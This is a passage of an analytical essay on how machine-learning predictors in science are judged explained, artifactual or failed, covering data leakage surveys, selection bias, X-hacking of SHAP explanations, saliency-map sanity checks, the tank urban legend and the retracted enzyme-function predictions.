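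This case should count as an artifact, because Gihawi and colleagues identified how the data processing had produced the accuracy. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the problem, because the normalization step would have tagged the samples again and the models would have been just as accurate. The original models used counts of named microbes, so someone could have called this case explained in 2020, as with the aftershock network in 2018.

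A coder who read only that *Nature* had retracted the paper, and not the reanalysis, might still choose "does not hold up". Poore's group has defended the underlying idea and reported that models can still distinguish cancers after changes to the methods. It seems best to treat any such model as a new predictor with its own outcome, because the original accuracy came from data that nobody should use.

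The human fragments miscounted in the first error may have differed between cancers for biological reasons. If so, some of the original signal did come from the tumors but was mislabeled, and the result was a mixture of real signal and artifact. Even then, the normalization error would be enough to make the reported accuracy meaningless.

### What the leakage survey counts

The best-known count of errors in scientific machine learning is Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey, which found 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. They drew these cases from 22 earlier papers about errors in particular fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, Jerdee (2025) used language models to filter about 5 million papers down to 1,000. Her search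 doubled the number of papers known to have leakage and pointed to thousands more.

None of these totals measures how common leakage is. That requires dividing the number of affected papers by the number examined, and 21 of the 41 reviews on the Princeton list don't report how many papers they examined. Those 21 reviews each name between 1 and 14 affected papers. The other 20 found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%.

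The 55% figure depends heavily on which reviews exist. The share of affected papers ranges from 15% in a review of brain imaging (18 of 122 papers) to 100% in reviews of family relations and satellite imaging. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560 affected papers, and without it the overall share drops to 48%. People may also be more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem there.

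The reviews also miss errors. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, and some leaks are visible only in the code. Princeton University notes that nobody could have caught the errors in the civil war studies by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their total a lower bound. This bound applies to the number of affected papers and does not establish what share of papers is affected.

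A paper with leakage can still have a roughly correct result. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) introduced different leaks into models for 2,047 datasets and measured how much the AUROC changed. Choosing among models by their test results added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starts added 0.045. Copies of test examples in the training data could add more than 0.07 in extreme cases. But calculating normalization averages from the full dataset, a mistake textbooks warn about, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005.

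Ellis and Patel's results look more alarming, since leakage raised average AUROC by 5% to 30% in their UK Biobank data. Their example of leakage is normalizing the data before splitting it. The number of features may explain why their results differ from Roth's. Roth expects the bias from this kind of mistake to grow with the ratio of features to examples. His typical dataset had about 1,900 examples and 18 features, while studies of blood proteins have far more features. Roth also warns that his results may not apply to images, so they are little help in judging the retinal networks.

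### Audits from 2026

Two recent audits used clearer rules for choosing papers, but they looked for flaws in methods rather than for predictors that fail. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues searched leading biomedical journals for studies that compared models' performance. These studies typically split the data into parts and test a model on each part after training it on the others. Any two training sets then share most of their data, so the results are not independent, but 204 of 210 studies (97%) used statistical tests that assume independence.

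In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the invalid tests found a difference between equally good models 19% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. A claim that brain scans predict dementia better than blood tests could easily be such a false alarm. Both predictors might still work, so the 97% is not a failure rate for predictors. It also leaves out the many studies with reporting too vague to assess. Zeng and colleagues started with 1,875 studies that compared models, and in 1,008 of them it was not clear that anyone had run a test or calculated a margin of error.

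Unlike the leakage survey, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample. The team searched a database for papers on predicting software faults, shuffled the 7,375 results within each year, and read them until they had about 20 relevant papers per year. Of the 101 papers they audited, only one had none of the nine kinds of problem they looked for, and the median paper had four.

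The 101 papers were a random sample of the estimated 1,585 relevant papers in the database. Only one had none of the nine problems, so the share of such papers in the whole group is probably below about 5%. But the nine problems include incomplete reporting, so a paper with several of them can still describe a model that works.

### Three denominators

Even if every predictor's outcome were correct and undisputed, people could still calculate different success rates from the same cases. An example is the hypothetical field of 120 predictors described earlier, with 42 explained, 33 artifacts, 19 that do not hold up and 26 unexplained.

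| Predictors in the denominator (invented numbers) | Explained | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 35% | If a team announces a new opaque predictor, how likely is follow-up to explain it? |
| The 101 left after removing those that do not hold up | 42% | If the reported accuracy does not simply vanish, how likely is follow-up to explain it? |
| The 68 left after also removing artifacts | 62% | If a predictor has found something real in the thing studied, how often can people work out what it is? |

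The 62% figure is the relevant one for the debate over whether people can understand what machines discover, because it excludes artifacts and results that didn't hold up when retested, which aren't discoveries. The 35% figure is more useful to a scientist deciding whether to spend a year on a surprising new predictor, since nobody knows at the start whether the predictor is a real discovery or one of those failures.

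The 42% is the least stable of the three figures, because it depends on how hard people look for the causes of failures. If nobody had investigated five of the artifacts closely, they would have been counted among the predictors that do not hold up. The second denominator would then shrink from 101 to 96 and the explained share would rise to 44%, even though the predictors were the same. The other two figures would not change.

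The 62% could be wrong in a different way, because some of the 26 unexplained predictors may be artifacts that nobody has recognized yet. If ten of them were, the last denominator would fall to 58 and the share would rise to 72%. So a researcher who wants to know how well people understand real discoveries has to search for artifacts among the unexplained cases too, including the ones that passed an outside test.

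People found out what the model relied on, whether or not it was a real effect, in 75 of 120 cases (62.5%). The similarity to the 62% in the table is a coincidence. This figure includes cases where people traced a model's accuracy to a faulty normalization step. Including them as successes makes sense for judging the tools people use to inspect models, but less sense for judging whether people can learn new science from those models.

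### Who gets checked

Critics tend to check claims that are famous or look suspicious, and such claims may fail more often than others. The aftershock and cancer papers both appeared in *Nature*, and the ten comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim repeated came mostly from highly cited articles. Kapoor and Narayanan point to evidence that papers that fail to replicate tend to be cited more than those that replicate, so picking the most cited papers may by itself raise the failure rate.

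When critics mostly check predictors with suspiciously high scores, they can greatly overestimate the failure rate for the whole field. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 published predictors have such scores, and that 60% of these would fail a careful check, compared with 10% of the other 900. The true failure rate is 15%. If critics check 40 of the suspicious predictors and 10 of the others, they should expect 25 failures in 50 checks, or 50%. That is more than three times the true rate, even if every check is done correctly.

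The critics could correct this if they recorded which group each predictor came from and how large the groups were. Weighting the two failure rates by the sizes of the groups recovers the right answer:

$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 15\%$$

Critics rarely say how they chose a paper. If they chose it because of a general feeling that the result was too good to be true, it is hard to count how many other papers would have raised the same suspicion.

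Selection probably works in the opposite direction when developers test their own models. A team that trusts its model has more reason to try it at another hospital, and a team that gets a bad result there can leave the test out of the paper. Rockenschaub and colleagues searched for later papers that tested the earlier models in their review and found no additional validations. Their figures therefore probably come mostly from developers who chose to test their models and publish the results. They saw no obvious publication bias among the results, but that can't show how the hundreds of untested models would have performed.

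## How the choice of model or image can produce a wanted explanation

Selection can also happen within a single case. A team trying to explain a predictor may train many models and make hundreds of pictures of what the models respond to, but readers see only the few in the paper. If the team picks the ones that support the most appealing explanation, the case can be recorded as explained because of that choice.

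### Many models with the same accuracy

Different models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. One lender's model might reject an applicant mainly because of income, and an equally accurate one mainly because of credit history. The statistician Leo Breiman described this as the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The models that perform nearly as well as the best one form a Rashomon set, which Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define as

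$$R_\epsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : M(h) \ge M(h_0) - \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of candidate models, $M(h)$ is the performance of model $h$, $h_0$ is the best model, and $\epsilon$ is the performance loss someone is willing to accept.

An analyst who chooses between similarly accurate models can favor one explanation over another without meaning to. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025), 10,000 logistic regressions used gene activity to distinguish tumors from normal tissue. They differed in which patients they were trained on and in how strongly the fitting penalized large weights. The average accuracy of strongly and weakly penalized models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes for the strongly penalized models in 73 of 100 random splits of the data, and for the weakly penalized models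 in none. Another gene, CCK, was in the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalized models and 87 for the weakly penalized ones.

Researchers often average importance over a range of penalties and report the top genes, but the result can still depend on the range they choose. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this. Each researcher's list mostly resembled that of a single model, and the middle of the chosen range largely determined which model that was (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists from a conventional range.

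### SHAP values

Researchers often use SHAP values to report which features a model relies on. These values divide a prediction among its input features. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals a person's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the prediction. It fills in hidden features with values from other people and averages the resulting predictions. Because a feature's credit depends on the order in which the features are revealed, SHAP averages the credit over all possible orders.

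Suppose a model's average prediction for heart disease risk is 10%. For one patient, it predicts 30% from age alone, 16% from blood pressure alone and 40% from both. If age comes first, it adds 20 points and blood pressure then adds 10. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 6 and age then adds 24. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 22 points for age (the average of 20 and 24) and 8 for blood pressure (the average of 10 and 6). These values add up to the 30-point difference between the average prediction and this patient's.

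SHAP values describe a model, and another model with identical predictions can have different ones. Suppose that a dataset records everyone's weight on two scales that always agree. In a model that multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the multiplier, $x_j$ is the person's value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average. One model could double the first scale's reading, another could double the second's, and another could add the two readings. All three make the same prediction for everybody. But for someone 10 kg above average, the first scale's SHAP value is 20, 0 or 10, depending on the model. An analyst who wanted to call the first scale irrelevant could do so at no cost in accuracy.

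### X-hacking

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) asked how easy it is to search for a model that has the desired explanation and is accurate enough to defend. They called this practice X-hacking, after p-hacking.

They used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each, they trained a baseline model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) with default settings. They then had a program search other kinds of models and settings for one hour, and calculated SHAP values for the resulting models. They had no agenda, so they arbitrarily chose to lower the ranking of whichever feature was most important in the baseline. An attempt succeeded if a model was more accurate than the baseline and that feature was not among its three most important.

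For about a third of the datasets, the search found no such model. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model had displaced the feature. The baseline was the exception in those datasets, so reporting a different model would hardly be misleading. The analyst has the most freedom in the remaining datasets, where only some of the more accurate models had displaced the feature. A reader who sees one published model can't tell which kind of dataset it came from.

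An analyst can also change the direction of an effect by choosing a different model. In data on heart disease, the baseline and some other models showed predicted risk either rising with height or unrelated to it. Several models more accurate than the baseline showed predicted risk falling with height, so someone could have published a plot suggesting that being tall protects the heart.

Sharma and colleagues then used a program that tried to raise accuracy and shrink a chosen feature's SHAP values at the same time, using earlier results to decide what to try next. They ran it for 12 hours on the four most important features of each dataset, 92 in all, and compared it with random search. For most features, the directed search matched random search's best result an average of three hours sooner. For the others, random search was ahead by about 55 minutes. The team describes directed search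 as three times faster for most features, but that figure may compare the two leads, three hours and 55 minutes, rather than the total search times. Neither search found a suitable model for 20 of the 92 features.

Directed search also pushed the top feature out of the top three within an hour in 15 of the 23 datasets, taking a median of 47 seconds in those 15.

How often X-hacking succeeds depends on how accurate a model must be to count as defensible. The accuracy of a random forest with default settings is a fairly low bar, and fewer models would meet a stricter one. Success also depends on how much information the features share. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy only if other features carried the same information. The more noise separated two related features, the less credit could be shifted from one to the other.

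They conclude that manipulation without a loss of accuracy is impossible when all features are independent. That seems slightly too strong if the SHAP values come from predicted probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each probability falls, so equally accurate models can still predict different probabilities.

Images probably offer more room than tables for finding a wanted explanation. The networks that recognized race from X-rays did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with all of it, so the same information must be available in many parts of the image.

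Woźnica and colleagues propose a score for how much the choice of model can change the explanation on a given dataset. They take a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well, and find the feature that is among the $k$ most important in the largest share of them. The score is 1 minus that share, so if the feature is in the top $k$ for 40% of the models, the score is 0.6. On 28 datasets, the important features varied considerably more among models built by H2O, an automatic model-building program, than among those built by another, AutoGluon. Part of this difference may come from measurement, because the team calculated importance the same way for all AutoGluon models but used a different method for H2O's deep-learning models than for its other models.

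A score of zero means only that the models agree about at least one feature, so it does not rule out manipulation, although Woźnica and colleagues write that it does. If every model ranks income first but they disagree about whether gender comes second, a lender can still choose a model that hides the role of gender.

### Detection and prevention

A reviewer who has the data can run a separate model search and plot how the explanation varies across the resulting models. Sharma and colleagues call this plot an explanation histogram. If the published value lies far out in the tail, the reason may be X-hacking or luck, or the reviewer's search may not resemble what a reasonable team would have tried. Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing the team's code with the description in its paper and with normal practice in the field.

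Preventing cherry-picking looks more promising than detecting it. Researchers could register in advance an analysis plan detailed enough to cover the models and settings that an automatic search may try. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations that state what change to a person's data would have altered a decision. It reports that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell cherry-picked explanations from ordinary ones, and it also recommends constraining the procedure instead of relying on detection.

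### Which images reach the paper

A team that studies photographs must also choose which saliency maps to print. In their 2025 study of sex differences in diabetic eyes, Delavari and colleagues printed maps for eight patients, four for each of two networks. The networks had classified all eight correctly. Because the maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, the team suggested that women with diabetes may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men at higher risk of the advanced stage of the disease.

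Researchers can have good reasons to study only correct predictions. A network that misclassifies an image may not have found the signal at all, and excluding errors can remove a confounder from a comparison. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared maps before and after further training. They used only images that their networks classified correctly both times, so that corrected mistakes couldn't account for changes in the maps.

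Delavari and colleagues checked that their eight examples were typical. They found the same pattern in two networks with different earlier training, published 16 more maps, chosen at random, for each, and report that the pattern held across the remaining correctly classified test images. They are therefore unlikely to have simply picked eight favorable examples.

Still, a network can give a correct answer by chance. The better network was right on 69% of 448 test images. If it recognized the sex in some images and guessed on the rest, it would have recognized 38% and guessed correctly on another 31%, so nearly half of its correct answers would be guesses. This estimate is rough because real networks have degrees of confidence, but some of the maps probably come from images in which the network found little evidence of sex.

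A more serious problem is that the patient's sex and the network's answer always match in correctly classified images. Each map shows what supported the network's answer. The maps could therefore highlight the macula because women's diabetic eyes differ there, or because this network uses that area as evidence of "female" in anyone's eye. The roughly 138 misclassified images could help separate these possibilities. If the maps highlighted the optic disc in women whom the network classified as men, the pattern would follow the network's answer rather than the patient's sex. Delavari and colleagues did not report maps for those images or any test on outside data, though they recommend outside testing as a next step.

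Researchers can easily avoid suspicion about their choice of images. *Unbiased identification of cell identity in dense mixed neural cultures* drew its example maps at random from the full dataset and published the random seed, the number that lets anyone repeat the draw.

### Testing the maps themselves

A representative map is still useless if it does not depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests for this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

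When the model's weights became random, maps made with Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but maps made with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from the other two methods together. The maps that hardly changed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple untrained program that outlines sharp boundaries in a picture.

The team made its maps of diabetic eyes with Guided Grad-CAM. The optic disc and vessels have some of the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph, so an edge detector would presumably outline them in both sexes. The difference between the men's and women's maps therefore probably came from the Grad-CAM half of the calculation. The team could have checked this by repeating the maps with random weights, but reported no such test.

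Researchers disagree about guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any method will highlight the bird, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a modified test that uses images combining several objects, and guided backpropagation passes it.

Some newer explanation methods, like some older ones, produce maps that barely change when part of the network is randomized. According to *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP maps were almost identical after researchers randomized the last three layers of a network. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomizing the last block of a network changed its answer for between a third and two-thirds of the images, while LeGrad maps stayed nearly the same.

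Passing the test also doesn't make a map informative, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) showed in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks to detect 14 kinds of findings on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on images from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test for both networks. They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, as a sensible map should, and checked whether this measure separated correct detections from false alarms. The table gives the measure's AUROC for one of the networks; 0.5 is no better than guessing.

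| Test images | Concentration of the map on the chest | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the first two sites, maps of false alarms were about as concentrated on the chest as maps of correct detections. Readers of a paper that printed only correct cases could therefore see very convincing maps without learning that the maps of errors looked just as convincing. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, since a map can fall on the chest and miss the disease, but Grad-CAM also did poorly on a stricter one. With this network, its brightest point fell inside the area outlined by radiologists in 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists.

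The choice of test matters as well. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven explanation methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. The test removed patches of each scan in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. A lower score meant a better map. When the patches were blacked out, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, nearly the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When the network was made to ignore the patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Blacked-out patches look like nothing in a normal scan, so they probably disrupt the network's output wherever they are. A researcher could therefore choose a standard-looking test either to praise Grad-CAM or to dismiss it.

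Elangovan and Ting found a similar reversal when they asked which of three chest X-ray networks kept the most stable maps during further training. InceptionV3 came first with one mapping method, and DenseNet201 came first with another. They also cite a finding that one in three studies of explanation methods rely only on anecdotal evaluation.

### What should count as explained

These findings show what selection can do, but not how often it has shaped a published explanation. Sharma and colleagues say they present no evidence of X-hacking in real research. Two models with different explanations may also both be right about the world. For example, if HMGCS2 and CCK both differ between tumors and normal tissue, as they may, a paper about either gene would be incomplete but not false.

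Testing an explanation on new data removes most of the problem. Delavari and colleagues did this for healthy eyes, using separate photographs. Suppose a team trains 50 networks and reports the one whose maps highlight blood vessels. If the team then measures vessels in new photographs and finds that men's vessels have more branches, the difference is real regardless of how the team got the idea. The finding could still be wrong, for example if the old and new photographs share an artifact, and the network may be using something other than vessels.

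A reasonable minimum test for counting a case as explained would have four parts:

1. The team fixed the model, the explanation method and the rule for choosing images before seeing any explanations, or else reported how the explanation varied across equally accurate models.
2. If the explanation came from a method such as saliency maps, it changed substantially when the team applied the same method to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons because many methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.
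3. The named features, measured separately from the model, predicted the outcome in data that played no part in finding them.
4. The features together accounted for a stated share of the model's accuracy, and the model's score fell when the team removed or altered them in the input.

The word "together" matters because the two scales are redundant. Either one alone accounts for all of the accuracy, and the other then adds nothing, so the share of accuracy credited to a single feature can be almost anything.

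The retinal network does not pass, because nobody has shown that its score falls without the vessel features that differ between men and women.

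## Why some artifact stories spread and many corrections do not

People who argue about opaque predictors mostly cite the cases they remember, which are a small fraction of those published. One of the best-known examples of an artifact in machine learning probably never happened.

### The network that detected the weather

In a common version of the story, US Army researchers trained a neural network on photographs of forests with and without camouflaged tanks. It classified new photographs from the same collection perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

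In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected dozens of versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American in some, Soviet in others, and made of plywood in others. In the earliest written version in the collection, from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, the reverse of the version above. One man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed differences in how two rolls of film had been developed, and said the researchers discovered their mistake within hours. In another version, they discovered it only after the network failed in front of military officials.

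Nobody has a source for the story, which is stronger evidence against it than the contradictions between versions, because people also garble true stories. The citations lead to other retellings, and many people who tell the story say it may be apocryphal. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), adds that nobody has come forward to say what really happened, although many people would have worked on such a project. He also noticed that one retelling dropped a caveat. The 1992 article introduces the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). In a book from the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words but left out "the legend of".

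Gwern traces the story to a question asked at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about 50 years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. The network might therefore have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but Fredkin didn't mention anyone checking this.

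Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who built a system in the early 1960s to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The classification would also have made a rumor hard to rebut. The project's preliminary studies had already used a step that removes absolute brightness from an image, so the system may have been unable to make the mistake.

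This reconstruction is plausible but not certain, since Fredkin's email doesn't name the speakers and a failure could be recorded in a classified report. Either way, the story has no documented predictor and doesn't belong in a count of outcomes. Someone who collected cases from textbooks might count it twice, because one version sets it in the 1980s and another in the 1991 Gulf War.

Gwern concludes that dataset bias, meaning artifacts that come from how people collected the data, is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car-recognition program's score fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it to another image collection. The drop was large, but the program had still learned something about cars. He also thinks modern networks are less likely to rely on overall brightness, partly because researchers routinely brighten and darken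 training images at random. He argues that if dataset bias often made working systems useless, people would have plenty of real examples to cite and wouldn't need a fictional one from fifty years ago.

That last argument assumes that real examples become well known. Kapoor and Narayanan's leakage survey lists hundreds of affected papers, and hardly any of them have become standard examples. (They are papers, not systems in use, so the survey doesn't refute Gwern either.)

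Gwern's own page includes several real artifacts that deserve to be better known. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich hired students to photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. They photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate until a saliency map showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects. In a competition to identify fish, the boat in a photograph predicted the kind of fish.

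Minsky told a similar story in the same recording as his version of the tank story. A friend in Italy had trained a machine to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the notes in one corner of the page differed between the two groups, and his friend confirmed that the machine was using them. This story has a named witness, Minsky, who says he found the flaw himself. The tank story is the one that became famous, even though Minsky gave no names, date or institution for it.

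### Wolves, huskies and snow

Another popular example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Unlike the tank network, this one existed, but its flaw was deliberate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained it to test whether people could detect a bad model with the help of LIME, their method for explaining individual predictions. LIME approximates a model's behavior around one example with a much simpler model, and for a photograph it can show which parts mattered most.

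The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. The classifier misclassified the other two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

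| Students' responses | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the students also saw the same photographs a second time, and no comparison group did so without explanations. The test was also fairly easy, since two of the ten photographs were clear counterexamples and snow is simple to see and name. The result can't be used to estimate how often such flaws arise by accident.

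Retellings tend to omit that the flaw was deliberate. Gwern quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network "learned incorrectly" that wolves are on snow and dogs are on grass. The original experiment tested whether people could find a planted artifact, but this version presents the artifact as a real accident.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an accidental artifact in a widely used collection of posts from online discussion groups. A classifier that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0% accurate on the collection's own test data but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would have scored 50%. The posts contained headers and authors' names that revealed the answer. After people removed many of these clues, a retrained classifier's accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test data but rose to 69.0% on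 the web pages. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not work elsewhere. Yet people retell the wolf example instead, perhaps because anyone can understand it from a single photograph.

### Errors in 453 enzyme predictions

A recent case from biology involves many more errors and has no such photograph. In November 2023, a team that included Gi Bae Kim and Sang Yup Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, published a network in *Nature Communications* that predicts what an enzyme does from its amino acid sequence. The network outputs Enzyme Commission numbers, four-part codes that run from the general type of reaction to the most specific details. An announcement on analytik.news quotes Lee as saying that the network "quickly and accurately predicts enzyme functions".

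In *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, Thomas (2025) explains why the paper looked convincing. The team trained the network on 22 million enzymes, and it did well on held-out test data. They examined its attention, meaning how strongly it weighted different parts of a sequence, and found that the heavily weighted parts were biologically important. They then predicted functions for about 450 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function, tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, and reported that all three were right.

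One of the three was a protein called YciO. The network had given it the same function as a related protein, TsaC. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied both more than a decade earlier and knew that YciO cannot perform TsaC's function in a living cell. In the test tube, YciO did carry out the reaction, but 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC under similar conditions (0.14 versus 2,800 nanomoles per liter per minute).

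The discovery led her and her colleagues to check all the predictions against databases and published experiments (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*).

| Verdict on the prediction | Number of proteins |
|---|---|
| Correct, but the function was already in UniProt, a public protein database | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt's description | 27 |
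| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Wrongly repeats a function predicted for other proteins | 126 |
| Total | 453 |

(Thomas, who wrote before the final version appeared, gives 135 predictions that were not new and 148 with implausible repetition.)

Only three predictions were both correct and new to the database. Even if all 42 uncertain ones were also correct and new, the total would be 45, or about 10%. Some of the errors are easy for a biologist to spot. The network identified one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, though none resembles one and experiments had already confirmed other functions for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the network had no useful information about a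 protein, it defaulted to labels common in its training data.

Part of the apparent success was leakage. For 121 proteins, UniProt already listed the same number the network predicted, and 87% of those entries were in the UniProt version that supplied the training data. The network can still extend known functions to closely related proteins, so the model as a whole is not an artifact. But the evidence does not support the claim that it can find the functions of hundreds of unknown proteins.

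This was not visible in the attention patterns. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues later applied a version of LIME to the network and found that correct predictions depended on a few amino acids, often ones with a known role in the reaction, while wrong predictions showed no such dependence. The comparison is weakened by their averaging the importance of each position over whole groups of often unrelated proteins, which can hide peaks in individual proteins. But if they are right, sensible patterns in familiar enzymes were a poor guide to how the network would treat unfamiliar ones.

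According to Thomas, the original paper had 22,000 views by June 2025 and was in the top 5% of research by Altmetric score, a measure of online attention. The correction was then a preprint, and she writes that it had not received even a fraction of the original's views or citations. The comparison is lopsided because the original had a head start and appeared in a better-known journal. The figures also predate the correction's publication in the journal *G3* in July 2025. Thomas picked this pair because the contrast was so striking, so it can't show how corrections usually fare.

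The errors came to light by chance, which is at least as worrying as the view counts. The team tested only three proteins, and de Crécy-Lagard knew one of them well. If the team had chosen three others, perhaps nobody would have checked the rest.

### Citations after a failed replication

Citation counts offer a broader test of whether unreliable results attract more attention. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers whose main findings other researchers had tried to replicate in three large projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap didn't change significantly after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations to failed papers mentioned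 the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. In separate prediction markets, experts predicted fairly well which findings would replicate, so reviewers might also have doubted the ones that didn't. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could not test whether journals accepted the papers because they were interesting, and they make no causal claim. Surprising results may be both more likely to be wrong and more fun to cite, even if reviewers treat all papers alike.

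Papers that failed to replicate had collected an average of 153 more citations over their lifetimes than papers that replicated. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that papers which replicate are "cited 153 times less", which sounds like a ratio, and UC San Diego's press release about the study, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase. The blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) points out that 153 is a difference. In the same post, Carol Ting objects to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether one repeat study reached statistical significance. A true finding can miss that threshold by chance, and another attempt might move the paper to the other group.

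A commenter on the post suggests that replicators may choose famous papers they expect to fail, which would make citations and failure appear linked when they are not. This objection seems weaker, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose projects with objective rules for selecting papers.

Other studies don't find the same gap. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a 2020 paper on psychology, reports that citations do not predict whether a finding replicates. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from another set of replicated studies, with the data favoring no relation by about 75 to 1. It also examines statistical errors in 45,144 psychology articles. Those with at least one error that changed whether a result was significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for the rest. But citations didn't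 predict the error rate once the analysis adjusted for the number of tests per article and other differences. An article with more tests has more chances to contain an error, so the raw gap may be weak evidence about quality.

Researchers seem to take some notice of failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate. They estimated that the average paper received 20.8 citations a year after the failure, instead of the 24.1 expected without it, a decline of 14%. The decline grew over time, though other events, such as new criticism of the same line of research, could have caused some of it.

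These results conflict less with those of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy than they seem to. Their 2021 study included 40 papers that failed to replicate, and Clark and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting the immediate drop takes about 100, so it could easily have missed a modest decline. A paper can also lose 14% of its citations and still have more than a paper that replicated. Clark and colleagues report estimates that 3% to 12% of later citations mention the failure, so the 3% in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is at the low end.

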